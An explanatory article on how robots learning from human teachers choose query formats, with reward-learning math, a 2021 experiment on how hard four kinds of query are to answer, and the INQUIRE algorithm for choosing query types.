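# Henny Admoni, Pallavi Koppol and Reid Simmons on how robots should question human teachers

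## What robots ask of human teachers, and how it affects what they learn

A robot can learn a task from a person instead of following rules that an engineer wrote in advance. The person might steer the robot's arm through the motion, score its attempts, pick the better of two attempts, or step in when something is about to go wrong. Researchers call this human-in-the-loop machine learning, a term that also covers software without a body, such as programs that learn to caption images. Many of these systems give the person queries, which are anything the learner presents for a response, such as one robot motion to rate or two to choose between. The designer chooses the form of the queries, which affects both the information the robot gets and the work the person has to do.

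Henny Admoni, Pallavi Koppol and Reid Simmons study how robots should question human teachers. Carnegie Mellon University lists Admoni as an associate professor in its Robotics Institute and head of the Human And Robot Partners (HARP) Lab. Koppol defended a doctoral thesis on interactive machine learning there in September 2023, according to the lab's *News Archive*. Simmons and Admoni jointly advise doctoral students, including Michelle Zhao, who is profiled by Siebel Scholars.

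Koppol, Admoni and Simmons study which kind of query a robot should put to a person. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (2021), they observed that designers often choose a query format for how much information it gives the learner, without examining how teachers perceive and respond to it. They proposed treating the teacher as a decision-maker with limited attention and imperfect judgment, not as an oracle whose knowledge is always equally easy to access. Admoni's March 2023 keynote, "Robot Learning as a Joint Human-Robot Interaction", fits this view.

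### Five ways to teach a robot to stock shelves

A warehouse robot that restocks shelves is the running example in Cui, Koppol and colleagues (2021), *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, a survey that Admoni and Simmons co-wrote. The robot has to learn where new items go and how to put them there. Its teacher could help in at least five ways:

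- **Demonstration.** The teacher produces an example of the right behaviour, say by steering the arm until the box stands on the correct shelf. The robot records a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish.
- **Rating.** The robot places the box by itself, and the teacher gives the whole attempt a single mark, such as a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.
- **Preference.** The robot proposes two ways of gripping the box and the teacher picks one. With more than two options, such as several possible shelf positions, the teacher ranks them.
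- **Correction.** The teacher watches the robot work and changes what it does, for instance by adjusting its grip when the hold looks unstable.
- **Segment critique.** The teacher marks parts of the motion as good or bad without changing them. The reach toward the shelf might be fine and the release clumsy.

Each of these is an interaction type, meaning a format for a query and its answer. Koppol and colleagues group the types into four archetypes. For example, preferences and rankings form one archetype, and corrections and critiques form another.

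### From answers to a reward function

An answer about one box is of little use unless it also helps the robot with the next one. In reward learning, the robot uses the answers to estimate a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour by how well it matches what the teacher wants. It can then look for high-scoring behaviour in situations the teacher never saw. Writing the rule by hand instead is hard to do well. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) point out in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that a rule an expert writes for the training environments may fail to produce the desired behaviour elsewhere.

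A common simplification is to make the reward a weighted sum of features:

R(trajectory) = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

The robot can measure the features, but it has to learn the weights, which reflect what the teacher cares about. Suppose the shelf-stocking robot scores two features from 0 to 1: how close a box is to similar products and how firmly it stands. The teacher's weights are 0.4 for closeness and 0.6 for firmness. Placement A scores 0.3 on closeness and 0.8 on firmness, so its reward is 0.12 + 0.48 = 0.6. Placement B scores 0.8 on closeness and 0.3 on firmness, so its reward is 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.5.

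A teacher who never made mistakes would choose A. The robot could then discard every pair of weights that puts closeness above firmness, because under those weights the teacher would have chosen B. Jeon and colleagues describe how, when the reward is a weighted sum, a comparison divides the space of possible weights in two and the answer determines which part the robot keeps.

### A model of an imperfect teacher

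Real teachers do make mistakes, particularly when the options are close. The usual model therefore gives every option some chance, and gives better options exponentially more of it. The probability that the teacher chooses an option is proportional to

exp(β × reward of the option)

and dividing by the sum of this quantity over all the options turns it into a probability. The number β stands for how reliably the teacher picks the better option. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as β grows the teacher comes ever closer to choosing the best option every time. Psychologists and economists use the same model, under the name of Boltzmann rationality.

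With two options, only the difference in reward matters. Placement A's reward is 0.1 higher than B's. At β = 20 the exponent is 20 × 0.1 = 2, and the teacher chooses A with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + 1), or about 88%. At β = 2 the exponent is 0.2 and the probability drops to 55%.

The same numbers determine how much the robot learns. Suppose it has narrowed the weights to two equally likely candidates, the true pair and its mirror image (0.6 for closeness, 0.4 for firmness), which swaps the rewards of A and B. When the teacher chooses A, the robot's confidence in the true weights rises from 50% to 88% if β is 20, but only to 55% if β is 2. The robot would need ten independent choices of A from the teacher with a β of 2 to become as confident as it would after one from the teacher with a β of 20.

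All this assumes that the robot has the right value for β. If it uses 20 for a teacher whose β is 2, it will assign 88% probability to something that should get 55%. So a query type that tires or confuses people can make their answers worse and also lead the robot to give those answers too much weight.

A more basic worry is that the model treats teachers' mistakes as random slips that become rarer as the gap between the options widens. Koppol and colleagues note that people get fatigued and lean towards positive ratings, and a steady lean is not random. Cui and colleagues object that researchers have assumed the same rational or noisily rational teacher in algorithms that learn from quite different types of interaction, despite ample evidence from psychology that people do not decide this way.

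### One formula for many kinds of answer

Preferences fit the model easily because the teacher can see the options. Jeon and colleagues showed how to extend the model to many other kinds of feedback. Their method requires specifying the set of options the person was choosing from, including unstated ones. It also requires a "grounding", a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour so that the reward function can score it.

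| Interaction type | Options open to the teacher | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the teacher could have shown | The trajectory shown |
| Rating | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Thumbs-up: the robot's trajectory. Thumbs-down: the one the teacher expected instead |
| Preference | The two trajectories on offer | The chosen trajectory |
| Correction | Every adjustment the teacher could have made | The robot's trajectory, bent smoothly to pass through the corrected point |
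| Segment critique (picking the best part) | Every stretch of a given length | The chosen stretch |

Jeon and colleagues take a thumbs-down to mean "worse than I expected" rather than simply a low score. They base this on experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how it did relative to their expectations.

Putting every kind of answer in one formula makes it possible to compare how much a robot can learn from each. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room with a rug, where the reward has weights for avoiding the rug, keeping it clean and reaching a goal. If the teacher compares two paths that both end at the goal, the answer can teach the robot about the rug but not about the goal. A demonstration teaches it about both, because the teacher could have gone somewhere else. However, the robot has to guess what the alternatives were, and a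 wrong guess can distort what it infers.

They also let the robot choose which type of feedback to request, based on how much each type was expected to reduce its uncertainty. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were the best choice early on, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning.

That ordering doesn't account for the burden of answering. Jeon and colleagues mention that feedback types may differ in how much they demand of people, in time for example, and say that adding these demands to the calculation would be straightforward. The arithmetic is easy, but someone has to measure the demands first. Cui and colleagues make a related criticism, that the method ignores human performance. The formula can include performance, because every answer can have its own β, but designers need experiments with people to find out whether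 someone correcting a moving arm is closer to a β of 20 or a β of 2.

### What people ask, and how long they take to answer

Cakmak and Thomaz had found in earlier work that human teachers sometimes ignore a robot's questions, especially ones they consider bad. This led them to compare three kinds of question in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (2012). A label query asks whether a motion was correct, so the answer is a binary rating. In a demonstration query, the robot sets up a starting position and asks the teacher to show the task from there. A feature query asks about some aspect of the task in general, such as whether the orientation of a bottle matters.

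Admoni, Koppol and Simmons first looked at what people ask when learning. Twelve participants watched two video demonstrations of each of four tasks, which were abstract versions of everyday jobs like making a sandwich or sorting laundry, and could ask as many questions as they liked. They asked an average of about 41 each. Feature queries made up 82% of these, label queries 14% and requests for a demonstration 4%.

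In the second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour soda, then answered its questions.

| Query | Seconds for the robot to ask | Seconds for the person to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 14.1 | 3.3 |
| Feature | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| Demonstration | 7.4 | 24.1 |

People took about seven times as long to answer demonstration queries as label queries. The gap narrows when asking time is included, because Simon had to perform an entire motion before anyone could label it. Asking and answering together took around 17 seconds for a label query, about the same for a feature query, and around 31 seconds for a demonstration query. Five feature queries had to be repeated because the participant had not understood them. Excluding those, feature queries took an average of 4.1 seconds to answer.

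Thirteen of the 18 participants thought feature queries were the smartest. Ten found label queries the easiest to answer, though the differences in ease were not statistically significant in a group this small. But label queries were not the most useful. Cakmak and Thomaz point out that a "no" rejects the whole motion even when only part of it went wrong.

The experiment could not show how much each kind of question taught the robot. Cakmak and Thomaz wrote Simon's questions in advance and did not tie the study to any learning method, so there was no learned skill to test at the end. Their study measured the teacher's side of the exchange. Jeon and colleagues later calculated the learner's side, using a formula in place of the human teacher.

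### Two routes from the query to the training data

The 2021 survey by Cui and colleagues tries to connect both sides in what they call a relationship graph. At one end is the problem specification, which states what the robot should achieve and under what constraints, for example grasping unfamiliar objects without colliding with anything. At the other end are the learning outcomes, meaning how the trained robot performs. The designer wants the outcomes to match the specification and can choose the interaction type to help achieve this. The interaction type affects the outcomes through the training data, which it influences in two ways.

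The type of interaction directly affects what a robot learns by determining what the robot can ask and how the teacher can answer. A robot that could make 100 different motions from its current position can request only one demonstration from there, but it can ask the teacher to rate any of 100 motions or compare any of 4,950 pairs. A teacher rating a motion may have only two possible responses, while a teacher making corrections decides at every moment whether to intervene and then how. The interaction type also determines what an answer implies. Algorithms typically treat a demonstration as the best thing to do, but a preference as showing only that one option is better than another. This weaker interpretation is useful because neither option has to be good, and a robot that learns from rankings can end up performing better than its teacher.

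When a teacher can only choose among options the robot offers, those options limit how good the data can be. Cui and colleagues describe a robot that offers two equally bad grasps, leaving the teacher no way to express how the robot should hold the object. In the exp(β × reward) model, the teacher is equally likely to choose either grasp whatever the value of β, so the robot would learn nothing from the choice even if the teacher were perfectly attentive.

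What a robot asks of people also affects its learning indirectly, by changing how they teach. Cui and colleagues define human performance as the ability to give accurate feedback, and collect evidence that it depends on the circumstances of teaching. Higher workload is associated with worse performance on tasks in general. People also demonstrate a task differently when they know a learner is watching, and may deliberately move inefficiently to make a point clearer. A robot that treats every demonstration as an attempt to get the highest reward will misinterpret such movements. Ratings are similarly ambiguous, because people use them both to comment on what the robot has just done and to signal what they expect it to do next.

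Both routes affect the amount of data, its accuracy and the range of situations it covers. For instance, demonstrations on a physical robot are slow, so a designer who relies on them may collect few examples, and a model trained on few examples can fit those but fail on others. The answers also shape what the robot does and asks next.

Earlier studies had found that interaction types differ in ease of use and in cognitive load, the share of a person's working memory that a task takes up. Other research had linked noisy or scarce data to poor learning. But Cui and colleagues stated that no existing work had directly studied how these differences in the teacher's experience affect what the learner learns. The idea that a tiring query format leads to a worse robot was therefore a plausible but untested inference from separate findings.

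Researchers also had no agreed way to measure how much a query burdens the teacher. They had mostly used the length of the interaction or asked people how much mental effort it took. Cui and colleagues criticize both measures because time leaves out part of the burden and people's own reports of effort vary enormously from person to person. They call for a unified set of measures that would apply to every interaction type. The closest proposal they cite, made by Erdem Biyik and colleagues in 2020, combines a query's duration, complexity and similarity to earlier queries, but it covers only comparisons.

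## The 2021 experiment on how hard four kinds of query are to answer

In 2021, Cui and colleagues called for measures of burden that would suit every interaction type. The same year, Koppol and colleagues applied one set of measures to four types in an experiment. Participants most disliked picking out the best part of an attempt, and they rated it the most effortful. Giving a demonstration was among the easiest, although it gives the teacher by far the most possible answers to choose from.

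### The teacher as a decision-maker

Koppol and colleagues describe a teaching session as a Markov decision process in order to treat the teacher as a decision-maker rather than an oracle. In this standard model, an agent repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action, arrives in a new state and receives a reward.

In robotics the agent is usually the robot, but here it is the teacher. The state is the learner as the teacher currently sees it, and the actions are the answers that the format allows, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down. After each answer the learner updates itself, by a rule the teacher may know nothing about, and this produces the next state. The reward increases as the learner's behaviour gets closer to what the teacher wants. (This reward is part of the model of the teacher. It is separate from the reward function that a robot estimates from the answers.)

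People can make bad decisions, so this model allows for the possibility that the format may affect their answers. It also separates the format from the learning method. The same thumbs-up could train a neural network or a much simpler program, so researchers can study what the format requires of people without choosing a learning method.

Koppol and colleagues use the model mainly to define queries and responses precisely enough to count the options a teacher faces. They do not solve it or fit it to anyone's behaviour.

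### Counting the options

They describe each interaction type with four numbers:

- **Query size:** how many of the learner's actions the teacher has to consider.
- **Response size:** how many actions the teacher gives in reply.
- **Intervention options:** how many ways the teacher can choose which steps to respond to. This is zero if the teacher has to respond to the query as a whole.
- **Response choices:** how many different answers the teacher could give.

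Suppose landing a spacecraft takes 10 steps, with 4 possible actions at each step. A teacher giving a demonstration chooses one of the 4 actions at each step, so there are 4¹⁰ possible demonstrations. A teacher giving a segment critique decides whether each step belongs to the good part, so there are 2¹⁰ possible critiques.

| Archetype | Interaction type | Query size | Response size | Intervention options | Response choices |
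|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing | Demonstration | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 |
| Categorizing | Binary rating | 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sorting | Preference | 20 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sorting | Ranking of four attempts | 40 | 4 | 0 | 4! = 24 |
| Evaluating | Segment critique | 10 | 0 to 10 | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 |
| Evaluating | Correction of three steps | 10 | 3 | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 4³ = 64 |

A preference has a response size of 2 because choosing one option ranks both. The correction row assumes that the teacher has the same four actions as the lander. If the teacher corrected all ten steps, there would be as many possible answers as for a demonstration.

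The four archetypes come from these patterns. In Showing, the teacher reviews nothing and must produce a whole behaviour. The teacher reviews one attempt and gives it one label in Categorizing, and puts several attempts in order in Sorting. Only Evaluating lets the teacher choose which steps to respond to.

More response choices can give the learner more information. An answer chosen from 2 possibilities conveys at most 1 bit, compared with 10 bits for one of 1,024 possibilities and 20 bits for one of 1,048,576. But Koppol and colleagues expected that as response choices and response size grew, the teacher's cognitive load would rise, and usability and performance would suffer. If so, demonstrations should have been the hardest kind of query to answer.

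### Landing a spacecraft and captioning photographs

The researchers recruited 150 people through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants. After discarding incomplete and duplicate entries, they had 144 participants aged 18 to 70, with an average age of about 27. Half worked on landing a simulated spacecraft upright between two flags, and the other half on captioning photographs.

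| Archetype | Lunar lander | Captioning |
|---|---|---|
| Showing | Fly the lander from the keyboard | Type a one-word caption |
| Categorizing | Give a video of one landing attempt a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Give a proposed caption a thumbs-up or thumbs-down |
| Sorting | Choose the better of two videos | Choose the better of two captions |
| Evaluating | Mark the best stretch of one video, using a slider with two handles | Mark the parts of the image that best justify a caption, using a grid |

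Every participant answered five questions of each of the four interaction types, all on one task. Before each set, they read instructions, saw an example of a good response and practised. The researchers used all 24 possible orders of the four types so that neither practice nor fatigue would systematically favour one type.

Koppol and colleagues chose simple versions of each archetype, such as a choice between two options instead of a long ranking. They assumed that any differences in how people experienced the archetypes would be visible even in simple cases. They also kept the buttons, controls and durations as similar as they could. They made the landing videos themselves, with equal numbers of successes and failures. The captions came from an existing image-recognition network.

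While answering, participants also had to watch a circle that changed colour and press a key whenever it turned pink. Psychologists call this a secondary task. The idea is that people react more slowly to the circle when the main task takes up more of their working memory.

The researchers also timed each answer and asked participants how confident they were in it. After each set of five questions, participants rated their mental effort and frustration, and how complex and easy to use the interaction type was. At the end they ranked all four types. Most of the ratings used single questions from two established questionnaires, because Koppol and colleagues worried that the full versions would tire participants.

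### Picking out the best part was the least popular

The table gives the statistically significant differences, along with the final rankings.

| Measure | Lunar lander | Captioning |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated mental effort | Highest for Evaluating; higher for Sorting than for Categorizing | Highest for Evaluating |
| Frustration | Highest for Evaluating | Highest for Evaluating |
| Ease of use | Lowest for Evaluating | Lowest for Evaluating |
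| Time to answer | Longest for Evaluating; longer for Sorting than for Showing or Categorizing | Longest for Evaluating |
| Confidence in each answer | Higher for Showing and Categorizing than for Sorting and Evaluating | Highest for Showing, then Categorizing, with Sorting and Evaluating below both |
| Reaction to the circle | Slower in Showing than in Categorizing | Fastest in Evaluating |
| Final ranking, best to worst | Showing, Sorting, Categorizing, Evaluating | Categorizing, Sorting, Showing, Evaluating |

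The results for Evaluating are consistent across both tasks, except for reactions to the circle. Participants took longer to answer Evaluating queries, rated them worst for effort, frustration and ease of use, and found them more needlessly complex than any other type.

The result for Showing was the surprising one. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people take mental shortcuts. Someone flying a lander does not consider a million possible flights, and someone captioning a photograph does not consider every word they know. The number of possible answers was therefore a poor guide to how many answers people felt they were choosing between.

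The mismatch is larger for the versions of Evaluating that participants used. The 1,024 possible critiques in the 10-step example include scattered sets of steps, but a slider with two handles can mark only one unbroken stretch, and a 10-step landing has 55 of those. So people found it harder to choose one of a few dozen stretches than to produce one of a million flights. The formula does not describe what participants did in captioning. It counts a caption as a single step, which would allow only two possible critiques, but participants were marking areas of the image.

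The kind of judgment involved might be a better explanation. A pilot can respond to one moment at a time, such as by levelling the lander when it tilts, but a participant looking for the best stretch of a video has to compare moments and decide where the good part begins and ends. Some of the videos showed failed landings, and participants might still have had to pick out the best part. The experiment cannot confirm this explanation, because Koppol and colleagues designed it to find differences between interaction types, not to explain them.

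The other three archetypes fit the original expectation somewhat better. Koppol and colleagues interpreted their results as showing that Categorizing is preferable to Sorting, and Sorting to Evaluating, which matches the growing size of the response. However, a binary rating and a preference both have two possible answers, so the number of answers cannot explain why Sorting was harder than Categorizing in the lander task. Participants had to consider two videos instead of one when Sorting, which may account for some of the extra time and effort.

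### People did not always prefer what was easiest

The researchers combined the individual rankings using a Condorcet method, which compares options two at a time by how many people ranked each one higher. Sorting came second and Evaluating last in both tasks. Showing came first and Categorizing third for the lander, and the two were reversed for captioning.

Ease alone does not explain these rankings. Lander participants ranked Sorting above Categorizing, even though they found Sorting more effortful, took longer over it and felt less sure of their answers. Captioning participants were most confident when typing their own captions but ranked that type third. The questionnaire had no question about what else mattered to participants. Flying a lander is a game, which could have raised Showing's ranking in that task but not in captioning.

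Koppol and colleagues conclude that the type of interaction people prefer depends on the task. That seems plausible, but the evidence is two tallies from different groups of people, with no statistical test of the difference. They chose not to compare the groups' ratings statistically because people use rating scales differently.

### Self-rated and measured load disagree

The paper's main finding is that Evaluating is the most cognitively demanding archetype in both tasks, but this rests on participants' reports of their own effort. Reaction times in the secondary task do not support it. In captioning, participants reacted to the circle fastest during Evaluating, suggesting that it imposed the lowest load. In the lander task, the only significant difference was that participants reacted more slowly while flying (Showing) than while rating (Categorizing), suggesting that Showing was more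 demanding.

Koppol and colleagues acknowledge the disagreement and note that earlier psychological research had found it too. They suggest that other, unknown factors may influence how much effort people feel they are making. They add that participants spent longer on the query types they rated as demanding, which gave them more opportunities to respond to the circle and may have affected their reaction times.

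The extra time probably isn't the whole explanation, because participants also spent longest on Evaluating in the lander task but didn't react significantly faster. One difference is that a participant can look away from a photograph to check the circle without missing anything, while a video keeps moving.

The circle may also be an unreliable measure of mental effort. Esmaeili Bijarsari (2021) reviewed the method in *A Current View on Dual-Task Paradigms and Their Limitations* and found that researchers typically invent a new secondary task for each study, with little evidence that it measures what they intend. She also warned that a physical main task tends to disturb the secondary one. This is a particular problem for Showing, because participants flew the lander with the keyboard and had to press another key for the circle. They might have reacted more slowly because their hands were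 busy, rather than because the query took more thought.

Self-ratings have problems, including the large differences between people that Cui and colleagues criticized. But each participant here rated all four types, so a habit of giving low ratings would have affected every type. The ratings also agree with the response times, so there is good evidence that participants experienced this form of Evaluating as harder work. It is still unclear whether it took up more of their working memory.

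### How far the results extend

Koppol and colleagues tested Evaluating only through credit assignment, in which participants pick out the best part. No participant corrected a robot, although the taxonomy puts corrections in the same archetype. Results for corrections could be quite different. If Showing is easy because people can act on what they see, a teacher who nudges a robot's arm away from a glass may find that easy too. The taxonomy groups corrections with critiques because both let the teacher choose where to intervene, but that freedom may not be what makes an interaction hard.

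Showing was also unusually convenient in this experiment, since participants pressed keys or typed a word. With a physical robot, the effort depends on the equipment. Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, had eight people demonstrate tasks to a robot arm. Average mental demand was 1.7 out of 7 when they guided the arm by hand and 3.9 when they used a joystick.

Other robotics researchers tend to assume that demonstrations take more effort than other queries. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, describe preference queries as a low-effort alternative to asking for more demonstrations. In *INQUIRE* (2022), Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, including Admoni and Simmons, gave a demonstration an example cost of 20, against 10 for a preference and 5 for a binary rating. In the lander task, however, people answered faster and more confidently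 when flying than when comparing two videos. Both views could be right, because steering a lander with a few keys is very different from moving a heavy arm.

The sessions were also short, with five questions per type, so the experiment can't show whether an easy format becomes tedious after a hundred questions or whether people get used to an awkward slider.

The experiment's biggest gap is that Koppol and colleagues did not train a learner on the answers or report how good the answers were. They estimated performance from response times and participants' own confidence, neither of which measures accuracy. A participant can be quite sure that a poor landing was a good one. In terms of Cui and colleagues' relationship graph, the experiment measured how the interaction type affects the teacher's experience, but not how that experience affects the quality of the feedback.

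The experiment gives no value of β, which represents a teacher's reliability in the usual model, for any of the four kinds of query. People who took a long time over the slider may have been struggling or taking care to get the answer right.

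## An algorithm that lets the robot choose the kind of query

The 2021 experiment compared kinds of query by what they demand of the teacher. To choose between them, a robot also needs to estimate how much it would learn from each, which changes during a session. A demonstration may be very useful when the robot knows nothing, but almost useless when it has already seen one from the same starting point. INQUIRE, the algorithm that Fitzgerald and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes a new estimate before every query. It chooses between demonstrations, corrections, preferences and binary ratings, and decides which trajectories to show.

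### How much an answer is worth

INQUIRE ranks queries by information gain, which is how much an answer is expected to reduce the robot's uncertainty about the reward function. Suppose the shelf-stocking robot has two equally likely hypotheses, one that closeness matters more and one that firmness does. Its uncertainty is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. It could ask the teacher to choose between two placements. The teacher would pick the first with probability 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.1 under the other.

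Whichever placement the teacher picks, the robot ends up 90% confident in one of the hypotheses. Its remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 × log₂(0.9) − 0.1 × log₂(0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

so the query has an information gain of 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A teacher who never made mistakes would provide the full bit. If the teacher were equally likely to pick either placement under both hypotheses, the gain would be zero.

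A real robot has to consider many possible sets of weights, so it works with a sample of them. For each sampled set w and each possible answer c, it calculates

P(c given w) × log₂( P(c given w) / average P(c) )

where the average is over all the sampled sets. It adds up the results for all the answers and averages the totals over the samples. An answer contributes most when some sets of weights make it much more likely than others do.

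Fitzgerald and colleagues took this formula from Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2020), in *Asking Easy Questions*, who had used it only to choose preference queries. It can also be written as a difference:

information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − teacher's uncertainty about the answer

In the example, the robot considers both answers equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Even if the robot knew the teacher's weights, the teacher would still pick the worse placement one time in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty.

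Subtracting the teacher's uncertainty makes the robot less likely to ask questions that people can't answer. An older method, volume removal, selects queries whose answers the robot can't predict. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. It might ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which splits the range in half, but the person can't see the difference. Bıyık and colleagues also proved that a query with two identical options gets the highest possible score under volume removal, even though its information gain is zero because the teacher is as uncertain about the answer as the robot.

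They tested both methods with 15 people in driving and throwing simulations, and with 12 people on a physical robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. They also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions in the two simulations, the only settings where the researchers asked about this.

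A question counts as easy here when the teacher clearly prefers one option, even if both options are long videos that are tiring to watch. The formula also has no term for the differences between formats that Koppol and colleagues measured.

### Accepted and rejected trajectories

To compare formats, INQUIRE needs the probability of each answer in each format. Fitzgerald and colleagues obtain it by turning every answer into a set of trajectories that the teacher has accepted and a set that the teacher has rejected. The probability of the answer is then

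sum of exp(β × reward) over the accepted trajectories / sum of exp(β × reward) over all accepted and rejected trajectories

This is the usual model of an imperfect teacher, and they set β to 20 for every format. The table applies the model to three placements of a box. Placement A has a reward of 0.6, and B and C each have a reward of 0.5.

| Answer | Accepted | Rejected | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
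| Demonstration of A | A | B and C | 79% |
| Preference for A over B | A | B | 88% |
| Correction from B to A | A | B | 88% |
| Thumbs-up for A | A | B and C | 79% |
| Thumbs-down for A | B and C | A | 21% |

A correction therefore counts as a preference for the teacher's version over the robot's. A thumbs-up counts as much as a demonstration of the same trajectory, which is generous, because people may approve of something that is only good enough. When INQUIRE estimates the value of asking for a rating, it instead compares the trajectory with the average of the others, but it returns to the full sets when it learns from the answer.

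The published formula for corrections compares each possible correction only with the robot's proposal, so the probabilities can add up to more than 100%. They should add up to 100%, because the teacher makes only one correction. If the robot proposes B, for example, the formula gives a probability of 88% for a correction to A and 50% for a correction to C. The information gain is a sum over all possible answers, so this error could make corrections look more informative than they are.

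### One round of questions

INQUIRE starts with a set of random guesses at the reward weights and then repeats these steps:

1. **Sample trajectories.** The robot generates possible trajectories from its current state by choosing actions at random. It has to ask from whatever state it is in.
2. **Find the best query of each type.** It calculates the information gain of every preference, correction and rating query that it could build from these trajectories. There is only one possible demonstration query, which is to ask the teacher to show the task from this state.
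3. **Compare the types.** It adjusts the best gain in each format for the cost of answering, and asks the query with the highest score.
4. **Update the weights.** It adds the answer to its record. It then draws new random guesses and adjusts each one to make all the answers so far more probable.

The average of the guesses is the robot's estimate of what the teacher wants, and their spread represents its uncertainty. All four formats use the same values of exp(β × reward), so the robot calculates these once per round and reuses them.

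The spread of the guesses depends partly on the settings. Callaghan, one of INQUIRE's developers, explains in a 2023 master's thesis, *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, that the adjustment in step 4 stops early to keep the guesses from bunching together. Stopping later would make the robot look more certain after the same answers. Bıyık and colleagues instead used a standard statistical method to draw samples in proportion to their probability.

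INQUIRE also plans only one query ahead. This is a common compromise, because planning the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general. In 2020, Bıyık and colleagues claimed that choosing one query at a time was mathematically guaranteed to come close to the best sequence. But *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) states that there is no such guarantee when queries are chosen by information gain.

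### Putting a price on the teacher's effort

A designer can give each interaction type a cost, such as the time or mental effort it takes to answer. INQUIRE then ranks queries by

score = information gain / log(cost)

Fitzgerald and colleagues set the costs at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a preference and 5 for a binary rating. Suppose the best demonstration query provides 0.9 bits of information and the best rating query provides 0.5 bits. The table shows the scores of both queries with these costs and with all costs multiplied by ten.

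| Query | Gain | Score at original costs | Score at ten times the costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary rating | 0.5 bits | 0.5 / log(5) = 0.31 | 0.5 / log(50) = 0.13 |
| Demonstration | 0.9 bits | 0.9 / log(20) = 0.30 | 0.9 / log(200) = 0.17 |

At the original costs, the rating scores slightly higher than the demonstration, even though it provides little more than half as much information. Multiplying every cost by ten gives the demonstration the higher score, although its cost is still four times the rating's. So the robot's choice can depend on whether the designer measures costs in seconds or in tenths of a second. A cost of exactly 1 would also make the formula divide by zero. Dividing by the cost itself would avoid both problems but would penalize demonstrations much more heavily.

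Bıyık and colleagues subtract the cost from the information gain instead. The designer then has to decide how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth, which is hard, but the robot can stop asking questions once every available query's cost exceeds its expected information gain. INQUIRE's score provides no such stopping point, because it stays positive whenever the expected information gain is above zero and the cost is above 1.

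The costs are guesses, and the high cost for demonstrations doesn't fit the 2021 lander results. If a demonstration cost 5, like a rating, its score in the example would be 0.56, easily the highest. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe their costs as an example and expect the right values to depend on the task.

A study with a physical robot gives some support for treating demonstrations as highly demanding. Merker and colleagues compared 12 people who answered preference queries with 12 others who gave demonstrations by moving the robot's arm. On a standard workload questionnaire, overall workload was 17.4 for preferences and 24.2 for demonstrations, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of that difference came from physical demand, which averaged 3.8 for preferences and 31.7 for demonstrations.

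### Four simulated tasks

Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE on four tasks with a simulated teacher, a program that answers queries from a known reward function:

- **Parameter estimation.** The robot has to work out eight hidden weights directly. Demonstrations were not available, because a demonstration would have given away the answer.
- **Linear dynamical system.** The robot learns how to control its movement towards a goal position. This also has eight weights.
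- **Lunar lander.** The robot learns to land a spacecraft upright on a pad, with four weights for its angle, speed, distance from the pad and final position.
- **Pizza topping.** The robot learns to place toppings evenly on the left half of a pizza. Each "trajectory" is just the position of the next topping. The four features are its two coordinates, its distance from the nearest topping and how far that distance is from 4 cm.

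They ran each test ten times, with 20 queries per run. In every task except parameter estimation, they tried both a fixed starting state and one that changed with each query. They measured how close the estimated weights came to the true ones, and how well the robot performed in ten test situations when it acted on its estimate.

Without costs, INQUIRE asked for corrections in the first 14 to 18 queries of the parameter estimation task and for preferences after that. In the other three tasks it asked for one demonstration and then switched to preferences, with an occasional further demonstration in the lander task. This order resembles the one Jeon and colleagues had found.

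Adding costs made the mix of queries more varied, with more binary ratings. The binary ratings appeared early in the linear dynamical system task, in the middle of parameter estimation and throughout the lander task.

The researchers compared INQUIRE with four learners that each used a single query type, and with a method called DemPref, which Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. They considered demonstrations informative but imprecise, and preferences accurate but low in information, so DemPref uses demonstrations to get a rough idea of the reward function and preference queries to refine it. In the comparison with INQUIRE, DemPref always began with three demonstrations.

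Fitzgerald and colleagues summarized each run by the area under its learning curve, which reflects both how quickly the robot learns and the level it finally reaches. INQUIRE had the best average across the tasks for both the accuracy of its weights and its performance. It also had the best average accuracy relative to the cost of its queries, using costs the researchers had chosen.

INQUIRE's advantage was clearest when the starting state was fixed. A teacher who demonstrates the same task from the same position does much the same thing each time, so a learner that can only ask for demonstrations soon stops learning. INQUIRE could switch to having the teacher compare trajectories it had not yet asked about.

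The comparison with DemPref doesn't fully establish Fitzgerald and colleagues' conclusion that adapting the query type works better than a fixed strategy like DemPref's. In three of the four tasks, INQUIRE mostly asked for a demonstration and then preferences, which is close to DemPref's order. But DemPref chose its preference queries by volume removal, the method that can favour identical options. Some of INQUIRE's advantage may therefore have come from asking better preference queries, or from using one demonstration instead of three.

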